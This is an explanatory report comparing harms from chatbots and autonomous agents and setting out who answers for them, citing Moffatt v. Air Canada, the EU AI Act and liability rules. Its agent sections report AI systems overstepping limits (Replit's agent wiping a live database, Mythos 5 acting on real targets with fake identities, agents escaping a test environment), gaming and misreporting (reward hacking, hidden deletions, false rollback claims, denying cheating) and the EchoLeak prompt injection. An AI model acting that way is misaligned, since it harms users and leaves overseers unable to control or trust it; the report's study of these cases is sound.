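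## How do these harms differ from those of autonomous agents?

An agent can act on its own mistake, while a non-agentic system's mistake does harm only when a person or a fixed procedure acts on it. An agent can also do damage through intermediate steps that nobody requested or saw. Many other harms are common to both kinds of system, including exposure of private data, false statements and use in unsuitable settings.

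### One refund, handled two ways

Suppose an online shop accepts returns within 30 days of delivery. It used to allow 60 days, and an old help page still gives that limit. A customer wants to return an £80 coat after 45 days.

If a shop's chatbot only answers questions, it may find an old returns page and tell a customer that she is still in time to return a coat. She posts the coat back, and a clerk checks the delivery date and refuses the refund. She has wasted her time and the postage, but the clerk has stopped a wrong payment.

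If the shop uses an agent, the agent looks up her order, reads the same outdated page, works out the amount, tells the payment service to send £80 and closes the case. The shop has lost £80, and the customer has no reason to report it.

| | Chatbot that explains the rule | Agent that pays the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes the last step | The customer sends the coat back, and a clerk decides whether to pay | The agent pays |
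| Steps nobody sees | Few: the customer reads the answer, though not how the chatbot found it | Most: the order lookup, the choice of rule, the calculation and the payment command |
| Permissions | Reading the shop's public help pages | Reading customers' orders and sending money |
| How fast errors multiply | As fast as people act on wrong answers | As fast as requests arrive |
| Whether the shop can undo them | It can correct the answer, but not give back a missed deadline | It must find each wrong payment and recover the money |
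| Records an investigator needs | The question, the answer, the help page and the model version | All of these, plus every command, every reply from the shop's systems, and the state of the order before and after |

The difference in speed is easy to calculate:

wrong payments = requests × error rate × share of errors that take effect

If 1,000 customers a day ask about refunds and 2% of them are wrongly told that they qualify, there are 20 errors a day. With the chatbot, perhaps half of those customers send something back, and the clerk catches 80% of the invalid claims, so the shop makes two wrong payments. With the agent, the shop makes all 20. If nobody notices for a week, the shop makes 14 wrong payments with the chatbot and 140 with the agent.

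A chatbot can be as harmful as an agent when it wrongly tells a customer that she is too late to return a coat. She will probably keep the coat, so her claim never reaches a clerk who could correct the mistake.

An agent also has more chances to go wrong. If a refund takes eight steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time, only about 92% of refunds will be error-free, unless the agent or the shop's software catches some of the mistakes.

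### What makes a system more agentic

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, identify four characteristics that tend to make a system more agentic, especially in combination:

- **Underspecification.** The operator sets a goal without spelling out how to reach it. The shop asks the agent to settle refund requests and lets it choose which records to consult.
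- **Directness of impact.** The system affects the world without a person in between. The agent sends the money itself.
- **Goal-directedness.** The system behaves as if its designers had built it to achieve a measurable objective. If the shop trains the agent to close as many cases as possible, it may grant refunds that no rule allows.
- **Long-term planning.** The system makes decisions that depend on one another over time. The agent might offer a voucher, wait for the reply and refund the money only if the customer refuses.

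Direct impact alone doesn't make a system an agent. Chan and colleagues point out that many factory robots work without people but do only one fixed job, so they are autonomous without being agents. The Arkansas care algorithm likewise did one fixed calculation and could not look for another way to reach a goal. The harms specific to agents come mainly from a system being able both to act directly and to choose its method.

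### Replit's coding agent

In July 2025 the technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent wiped a live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change the live system. The database held records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.

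The agent then told him that he could not restore the data with a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier state. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. The Stack, a technology news site, found that Replit's introductory documentation described a rollback that covers database changes. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss might have become permanent. Any chatbot could have given the same false answer, even though it could not have taken the action that caused the loss.

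When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had panicked. That reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can give a plausible account of its behaviour even when the account is wrong.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: automatic separation of test databases from live ones, a better rollback system, and a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. Separating the databases is probably the most dependable, since an agent without access to the live database can't delete it even if it ignores instructions.

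Most agent failures that users report are less serious. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 such reports from public posts. A language model labelled 17.2% of them as involving destructive actions, but only 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. It rated 78.8% as causing no real damage or a recoverable loss. Nobody has verified the reports, and many come from sites for programmers, who often keep earlier versions of their work. Mistakes may be harder to undo when an agent sends payments or e-mails.

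### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that some of the agents it was testing had acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity exercise with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

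Ten runs in 122 is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to complete legitimately, though agents also misbehaved in runs where it could be completed that way. AISI had no system for watching the runs as they happened, and discovered the problem when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers.

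The researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers had similar but less prominent problems.

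Agents are harder to test than chatbots. A shop can check a chatbot by asking it a thousand questions and marking the answers. The same test could show that an agent knows the refund rule, but not that it will follow the rule when it has access to a payment system and a target to meet. AISI (2026) notes that this gap between knowing a rule and following it matters outside laboratories too, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervising them.

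### Agents that cheat

Agents sometimes complete a task by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. The agent may tamper with the program that scores its work, or meet the goal as worded but defeat its purpose. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

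Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often 20 models cheat. It averages the share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios. The table gives the results for six of them.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

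The large gaps are more reliable than the small ones. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but its confidence interval runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The rates probably don't carry over directly to office work, since the test scenarios have to give agents a chance to cheat. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, though it pays for these public tests itself.

An answer-only system cannot change anything, so it cannot do the equivalent of deleting another team's file. The nearest parallel is the flattery in the withdrawn GPT-4o update. Both problems can arise when training rewards something easier to measure than good work, but an agent can alter the thing its users are trying to measure, whereas the chatbot could only write a flattering answer.

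Users can't rely on an agent to tell them when it has cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models AISI tested cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked.

Cheating can also spread when agents work together. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents running on six models. When agents saw a teammate's cheat that had passed the check, 94% of them cheated too. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

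These agents could read one another's submissions, which not every team of agents can do. But the result shows how a single bad step might spread through a company's agents within hours. A chatbot's wrong answer usually stays in one conversation until a person copies it elsewhere. It can still spread, as the fake references in scientific papers did, but more slowly.

### What an investigator needs to know

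If the shop's chatbot gives a wrong answer, an investigator can often find the cause from the conversation and the help page. If the agent makes a wrong payment, the error could have come from any step, so the investigator has to reconstruct the whole sequence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sorts the possible causes into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training or its standing instructions. Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an outdated web page or a tool with too many permissions. Cognitive errors are visible flaws in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking a date, though the term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

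To tell these causes apart, investigators need three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs.** These contain every prompt, outside document, reasoning trace, answer and action, with the time of each. They should cover the surrounding software as well as the model, because a program that cuts off an error message can mislead a model that is working properly.
- **System documentation.** Investigators need the exact version of the agent, a history of changes, and sometimes access to the system so that they can rerun the incident.
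- **Tool information.** This covers what each tool let the agent do, how the agent got access to it, which errors occurred, and the state of the tool before, during and after its use.

In the refund case, an activity log would show that the agent had read the old page. Tool information would show whether the payment service had a spending limit. Without both, the shop might replace the model when it only needed to delete the old page.

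The quantity of records can also make an incident hard to investigate. In another incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that investigators had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts in six days. Reasoning traces can also mislead investigators. Ezell and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process behind its actions, and the invalid justifications in AISI's simulations suggest the same.

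Incident databases built from news reports can't replace these records. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, lists the data loss as permanent, although Lemkin got the data back.

Keeping full logs puts customers' privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation needs more time. They also suggest longer storage where mistakes could be especially serious, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions. But those logs may contain customers' addresses, purchases and complaints, and stored prompts can be stolen, as Together AI's samples were. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible under a zero-retention agreement.

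For the shop, a sensible compromise would be to keep a permanent record of each payment and the rule behind it, and to delete the full conversation after the period for complaints has passed. Deleting the conversation would make it harder to investigate a fault discovered much later.

### Why non-agentic systems can do more harm in total

An agent can be more dangerous per use and still do less harm overall if far fewer people are exposed to it. In the refund example, the agent causes ten times as many wrong payments per request as the chatbot. If the chatbot handles more than ten times as many requests, it causes more wrong payments in total. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, so an error that seriously harmed one in a million of them each week would have harmed 800 people weekly.

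One tool that only makes suggestions can also harm many people. Chan and colleagues cite reporting from 2022 that a rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States. The software recommended rents, and landlords decided whether to charge them. No individual recommendation would look like an emergency, and a tenant might never learn that the software existed.

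The British visa case was more severe for each person, although the software only flagged recordings. The Replit agent acted directly on a live system, but it affected one project and the owner recovered the data. These cases show that a system's power to act is a poor measure of the total harm it causes. Journalists and researchers chose them because they were striking, so they are not evidence of which kind of system is more harmful on average.

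Agents are also prone to the three failures of non-agentic systems. To pay a refund, the shop's agent must read the customer's order and address, and it may send them to a model provider several times during one task. The data could be exposed in each transfer. The agent also needs credentials for the shop's systems, and it might expose those, as Together AI's coding agent did.

A false statement in an agent's unreviewed output is harder to catch because it may be an intermediate result. The shop could ask a clerk to approve every payment, but a clerk who sees only "eligible, £80" has little to check and is exposed to automation bias. A useful approval screen would show the delivery date and the rule side by side. The agent can also be wrong for its setting. An agent that works well for coats may cause trouble if the shop starts selling hearing aids, which might need different rules on hygiene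 and repairs.

### Assistants between the two

Many assistants can read e-mails, files or web pages but cannot send money or delete anything, so they seem closer to chatbots than to agents. Their access to outside text exposes them to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document and the model treats them as if they came from the user.

In 2025 security researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An attacker could send an e-mail with hidden instructions that made the assistant disclose private information from the user's account, even if the user didn't click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after the researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues treat Copilot as an agent in describing the case, although most users probably thought of it as a way to ask questions about their files.

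The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The shop's original chatbot reads only public pages, so it lacks access to private data. If the shop lets it read customers' orders and incoming e-mails, the chatbot still can't pay a refund, but it may be able to leak an address. A deployer can reduce this risk by removing any one of the three, without deciding whether the product counts as an agent.

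The risk also depends on the model, and a model can handle one danger well and another badly. Faisal reports that Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest in Gray Swan's tests of resistance to hidden instructions, but that they cheated more often than the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Is non-agentic AI the safer path?

Some researchers think developers should build powerful AI that answers questions and leaves actions to people. Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early case for such systems, which he called "tool AI", in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). A tool calculates which action would best serve a goal, then shows the user the result, the likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent makes the same calculation and carries out the action. Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which suggests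 a route that the driver can take or ignore.

The appeal of a tool that only gives advice is that its designer doesn't have to specify the goal perfectly. If the fastest route goes through a flooded street, the driver can reject it, whereas a machine that pursued only speed might drive into the water. This is a good argument when users can see what is wrong and are free to refuse, but many users of real products are not in that position. A doctor who sees a NarxCare score can't easily check it and may fear the consequences of ignoring it. In Arkansas, nobody considered the algorithm's number before it took effect. Karnofsky distinguishes tools from agents by what the software does, but the safety he expects from tools depends on whether the workplace lets people check and reject the output.

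The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools will tend to lose to agents for two reasons. First, a person who must approve every action is slow and expensive, so a company that removes this person can undercut one that does not. Second, a system that can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run or which calculation to do next will often learn more than one that waits for instructions. Agents may therefore become better even at answering questions.

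Chan and colleagues also expect AI systems to become more agentic. A less agentic system by definition needs more human intervention, which costs money, and an agent with more freedom can find solutions that people would miss. They add that military competition and scientific prestige encourage developers to build such agents, and that some agency can emerge as models improve, even if nobody designs it. Products such as Otter.ai, which began as a transcription tool and now joins meetings by itself, fit this prediction.

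The economic argument is strong, but it depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose a share *e* of the agent's refund decisions are wrong, a clerk catches a share *c* of the errors, each error costs the shop *L*, and each check costs *w*. Checking every decision pays for itself when

e × c × L > w

If an agent gets 2% of decisions wrong, each error loses £80 on average, and a clerk catches 80% of the errors, checking saves £1.28 per decision. If a two-minute check costs 50p, the shop should keep the clerk. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.5%, checking saves only 32p, which is less than it costs, so the shop has a reason to let the agent work alone, as Branwen predicted.

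But *L* includes only the losses the shop bears. If the agent wrongly refuses an £80 refund, the customer loses the money and the shop keeps it, so a shop that looks only at its own accounts may remove the clerk too early. Rules that make deployers pay for such mistakes would add those losses to *L*. Branwen explains why companies want agents but says less about how customers, insurers and regulators can change what companies want. Companies can also go back to tools for part of the work, as Replit did when it added a mode that only plans.

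In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues made a newer case for non-agentic AI. They worry that current training methods could produce agents that deceive people or resist being switched off. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect how uncertain it is.

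Bengio and colleagues partly accept that others will build agents anyway, so they suggest using the Scientist AI as a guardrail. Before an agent acts, the guardrail would estimate the probability of the action causing harm, and other software would block the action if that probability was too high. A good guardrail might have stopped the deletion of Lemkin's database. AISI's test adds support for the general worry about deception, but it does not show that a Scientist AI would work.

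The Scientist AI proposal mainly addresses catastrophic risks from very capable agents. Avoiding those risks would not prevent the ordinary harms of non-agentic systems. A hospital could still send patients' records to a Scientist AI through an insecure router. A hurried official could still treat a 70% probability as a fact, and a company could still use the system on people unlike those in its tests. Honestly reported probabilities would help careful readers, but the experiments on human review give little reason to expect every reader to be careful.

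The guardrail would also need a threshold for blocking actions, which is hard to set when harmful actions are rare. Suppose one action in a thousand is harmful, and the guardrail catches 95% of harmful actions while wrongly blocking 1% of harmless ones. Only about 9% of its blocks would be correct. Staff who keep seeing good refunds blocked may raise the threshold or switch the guardrail off. A company might reasonably accept many false alarms for actions as destructive as deleting a live database, but for an £80 refund, it could get much of the protection from a daily spending limit.

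## Who is responsible for preventing and repairing the harm?

Developers, deployers and users share the responsibility because each controls a different part of the process that leads to harm. In the hospital example, the developer of the transcription tool can measure how often its model invents sentences and improve the model for every customer, but doesn't know which patients a ward treats. The hospital does, and it also sets the doctor's workload. The doctor is the only one of the three who heard the patient, but usually can't change the software or the schedule.

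The three also differ in how much they can pay. Compensation that a large AI company could easily afford could ruin a small clinic or an individual employee. But even a well-known developer can run out of money, as Character.AI did after families sued it over users' deaths.

### What developers require of their customers

AI developers set conditions in usage policies, which customers accept when they use a model. The current versions are Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026; OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November; and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024). Customers who build on Google's Gemini models must also accept its *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026).

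| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal legal or medical advice | A qualified person must review it before the individual gets it | Nobody may offer others a tool for advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is involved | The Gemini terms ban medical advice and clinical use, and warn against relying on legal advice |
| Decisions about jobs, housing, insurance and similar matters | A qualified person must review them, with a few exceptions | A human must review high-stakes actions | A human must supervise automated decisions that damage people's rights |
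| Telling the affected person about the AI | Required | No general rule | No general rule, but customers may not deceive people by presenting AI content as purely human work |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules. The person who reviews a model's output must have the training to judge it and the authority to change it, and stays responsible for the result. The rules cover eleven areas, including public benefits, insurance claims and workers' shifts. In 2025, these requirements applied only to outputs that reached consumers. They now apply to anyone who uses Anthropic's models for recommendations in these areas, so an insurer that uses Claude internally to decide claims has to follow them too.

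Anthropic allows some decisions to be made without review if they wholly favour the individual, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a benefit. This makes sense because a wrong refusal harms the customer, as in the refund example.

Other exceptions leave gaps. Anthropic exempts internal drafting and summarising, which probably includes much of an AI scribe's work, although a false sentence in a medical note can change a patient's treatment. It also exempts applying a fixed formula when the model makes no judgement about the individual, so a chatbot that applied Arkansas's faulty care formula might need no reviewer.

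OpenAI's rule on professional advice applies to people who build or offer tools for others. Someone who asks ChatGPT about their own rash doesn't break it, and no doctor has to see the answer. The 2025 version was worded more broadly, but the law firm Baker Donelson pointed out that ChatGPT would keep answering such questions and that the change was essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such disclaimers as shifting liability from developers to users.

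These policies are also hard to enforce. Anthropic monitors use and can suspend a customer, but it can't see whether a doctor read an answer before passing it on. None of the three companies reports in its policy how many customers comply. A patient usually has no contract with the model's developer, so they may have no way to enforce the rules.

### Is safety a property of the model?

Developers usually publish a safety report, often called a system card, with a major new model. OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5, a typical example, covers harmful requests, attempts to bypass the safeguards, invented facts, flattery, answers to health questions, and dangerous capabilities in biology and hacking. These tests measure how the model responds to chosen prompts, but not how carefully a hospital's doctors check its answers, how long a reseller keeps users' prompts, or whether the hospital's patients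 resemble the test cases.

A developer can study some of this with a partner. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of 39,849 patient visits. Clinicians who had an AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The clinics had worked to get staff to use the assistant properly, so a hospital that only installed it might see less benefit.

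Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that testing a model on its own can rarely establish that it is safe, because that depends on where and how people use it. They give the example of a phishing e-mail, which may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link in it. The danger is in the linked page, which the model has no access to, so a model that refused to write any phishing e-mail would have to refuse to write e-mails at all. They conclude that most defences against misuse, such as software that scans incoming e-mail, belong outside the model.

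Liability is harder to settle because safety is not a property of the model. If it were, developers could pay when their guarantees failed and owe nothing otherwise. Narayanan and Kapoor point instead to the "least cost avoider" principle, which places responsibility on whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply. They also think developers have a moral duty to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, since developers profit from the beneficial ones.

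Their essay is mainly about misuse. They explicitly leave out overreliance on legal and medical advice, and accept that studying models makes sense for that problem. But part of their argument still applies to overreliance, because a transcription model has no information about whether the doctor will read the note before signing it.

Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or the place where people use it. One reason to agree is that a developer's defaults reach every deployment. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update, the change reached ChatGPT's users within about a day, without any action by employers or parents. GPT-4o also produced fewer false citations than GPT-3.5, which helped careful and careless lawyers alike.

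The same default can work well in one place and badly in another, as happened with Epic's first sepsis model. Under the least-cost principle, developers should be responsible for errors that appear wherever people use the model, and deployers for errors that only a local test would reveal.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a deployer's responsibility, the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), concerns a discount on two plane tickets. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The site's chatbot said that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But its answer linked to a page that excluded applications after the trip.

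Moffatt paid the full fare both ways, applied for the discount on 17 November and spent months exchanging e-mails with the airline. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. Moffatt, who had no lawyer, then took the airline to the tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia.

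Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, understood the airline to mean that the chatbot was legally distinct from the company and had to answer for its own conduct, and called this "a remarkable submission". This now well-known argument is Rivers's reading of the airline's position, and the airline may not have put it that way. He held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

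To win, Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline had been negligent, that relying on the chatbot was reasonable, and that doing so had cost money. Rivers accepted all five points. The link did not free the airline from liability, because customers have no reason to think one part of a website is more accurate than another.

Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. By the decision's own figures, the damages should have been C$20 higher, because he made two C$10 arithmetic errors.

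The Air Canada chatbot ruling is less important as law than its fame suggests. The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but never gave the tribunal the text, so a better-prepared company might succeed with that defence. The chatbot's developer was not a party, and the ruling doesn't settle whether an airline could recover its loss from a supplier.

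The result still fits the least-cost principle. Air Canada wrote the fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them, whereas its customers would have had to double-check every answer.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides duties between the developer, which it calls the provider, and the deployer. The main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. An airline's customer service chatbot would not normally count as high-risk, so these rules would not have helped Moffatt.

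Responsibility depends largely on a system's intended purpose, which is the use the provider describes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Deployers must follow those instructions. A company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, for example by turning a general chatbot into a tool that ranks job applicants.

Providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override them, stop them and stay aware of automation bias. Awareness is a modest safeguard, since flawed advice misled even the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI.

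Deployers have more practical duties. They must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. They must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps make decisions about them. The requirement for authority matters most for someone like the doctor who fears punishment for ignoring a NarxCare score.

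The Act also bars police from basing a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on a face match from recorded footage. Detroit's police might have satisfied this rule in Robert Williams's case because they also held a line-up, even though it added little evidence.

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. They have to describe who could be harmed and how, who will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. This duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scores or for life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers are exempt, so a coffee chain would not have to make this assessment for its scheduling software.

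None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment or to decide who gets essential services. For AI built into regulated products, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. National Law Review lists medical devices among these products. Once the duties apply, deployers that break them can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the money will not go to the people harmed.

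### Compensation for defective software

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for damage caused by defective products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including AI that runs on the maker's servers. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. The maker can't exclude this liability in its terms of use.

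Proving a defect in an AI model would be hard for most patients, so the directive eases the burden of proof. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and if the maker refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes either one excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The maker stays liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

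The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses, discrimination or breaches of privacy by themselves. In the hospital example, a patient who had a stroke because of a false sentence in her record might have a claim against the tool's maker. A patient whose recording leaked would normally have to rely on data protection law, and a customer in Moffatt's position would have no claim under the directive.

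It is also unclear whether a chatbot's bad advice counts as a defect, because the directive treats software, but not information, as a product. In 2021, under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which an Austrian newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader was injured. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's answer is like the newspaper's advice, but an injured user could reply that the product is the software that produced the answer.

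The directive applies mainly to manufacturers, so someone harmed by a deployer's carelessness still depends largely on national law to claim compensation. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier but withdrew it in 2025.

### When should the user take the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who gets the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Many people blamed the operators, but a light in the control room had misled them. It showed only that a valve had received the signal to close, not that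 it had closed.

Rules that require human review can put people in the same position. A hospital might expect a doctor to approve sixty AI-written notes a day and then treat every false sentence as the doctor's mistake. Anthropic's policy carries this risk because it holds the reviewer responsible for accuracy, although it also requires that the reviewer be able to change the output.

People may blame users partly because they can't see what happened before the system reached the user. For *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 Americans and found that participants widely knew about visible failures such as hallucinations but often missed problems in how developers build and release a system. The paper also cites research by David and colleagues, in which Americans gave governments and individuals significantly more responsibility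 for governing AI than they gave companies.

There are still good reasons to hold professionals to their duty to check. A lawyer signs the brief and can look up a case in minutes, while the client usually can't tell a real case from an invented one. If courts accepted "the AI made it up" as an excuse, lawyers who checked their cases would be doing unpaid work that others could skip.

It is fair to hold a person responsible for an error if they had the information, time and authority to stop it. The lawyers in the Avianca case could have checked their citations and withdrawn the brief, so the sanctions against them were reasonable. The listeners in the English-test case lacked the authority, because rejecting a flag rarely cleared the candidate. If a hospital gives a doctor one minute to check a note that takes three, the hospital should bear most of the blame for what the doctor misses.

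*When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in Utah in which the court sanctioned the attorney responsible for a filing that cited invented cases. The law firm dismissed the law clerk who had prepared it. The clerk may have been careless, but the attorney had the final duty to check the filing.

### What organisations do after an incident

Popchanovska's team also studied how organisations, courts and regulators respond to AI incidents. They took 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one news article for each, and used a language model to extract and classify the responses. The table shows how often each type of response appeared among the 6,893 entries they classified. It gives ranges because the results differed between databases. One entry can include several responses.

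| Reported response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Legal or regulatory action | 34–45% |
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Restricting or withdrawing the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation, other financial measures or limits on sales | 13–16% |
| Training or support for people | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

Few victims seem to receive money. The financial category also includes measures such as removing an app from an app store, and the percentages leave out 2,803 entries that the model classified as having no response or no AI incident. Even if every financial measure were a payment to a victim, such payments would appear in at most about 11% of all entries. Private settlements could make the true share higher.

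The legal figure is probably too high for ordinary incidents, because news articles report lawsuits more readily than repairs made without publicity, and because this category includes criminal cases against people who deliberately used AI to do harm. Denial is probably undercounted, because a company that stays silent rarely makes the news. The study counts promises as well as completed actions and does not measure whether any response worked.

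*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) examined 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 and found few legal actions or corrective measures. This is a bleaker finding than the other study's, but the two studies chose different incidents and counted responses differently, so they don't necessarily conflict. The 2025 study also found that developers and the organisations using AI report too few incidents, which fits the evidence that companies rarely disclose them to investors.

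Companies' repairs can be incomplete. The technology site CNET corrected more than half of its AI-written stories and told staff it would stop using AI to write them, but a month later it was reportedly preparing to start again. In another case, ChatGPT falsely said that a Norwegian man had killed two of his sons and gone to prison. It later began searching current news articles, which may prevent similar errors. The man filed a complaint asking for OpenAI to be fined, but the articles that Popchanovska and colleagues analysed report no decision.

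### How Arkansas's error came to light

The people who lost home care in Arkansas needed a lawsuit to find out what had gone wrong. Before 2016, nurses assessed each person and used their judgement to set the hours of care. A new algorithm instead sorted people into groups with fixed hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and needed help to get out of bed, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. The nurse who assessed her could not explain the cut.

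Legal Aid of Arkansas, which represents people who can't afford a lawyer, sued the state. The Verge reported in 2018 that the lawsuit revealed the vendor had installed a version of the algorithm that didn't account for diabetes problems. The vendor had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which gave hundreds of people wrong results and, in most cases, fewer hours.

The vendor and the state could each have prevented part of this harm. The vendor could have compared its software with the original design. The state could have run the algorithm on past cases and asked nurses to examine the largest cuts before anyone lost care. The nurses could see that a result looked wrong, but under the new procedure they could not restore the hours. Blaming them would have made them a "moral crumple zone", a term for people who are blamed for a system's failure though they had little control over it.

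The EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk system plays a part in a decision that significantly affects them. The deployer must explain the system's role and the main reasons for the decision. If Dobbs's notice had listed the conditions that the algorithm counted, she or her doctor might have spotted the error sooner, without a lawsuit.

In 2018 a state judge ordered Arkansas to stop using the algorithm because the agency had not properly notified the public before adopting it. The judge did not base the order on the algorithm's coding errors, so if the agency had given proper notice, people would have needed a different legal argument to stop it.
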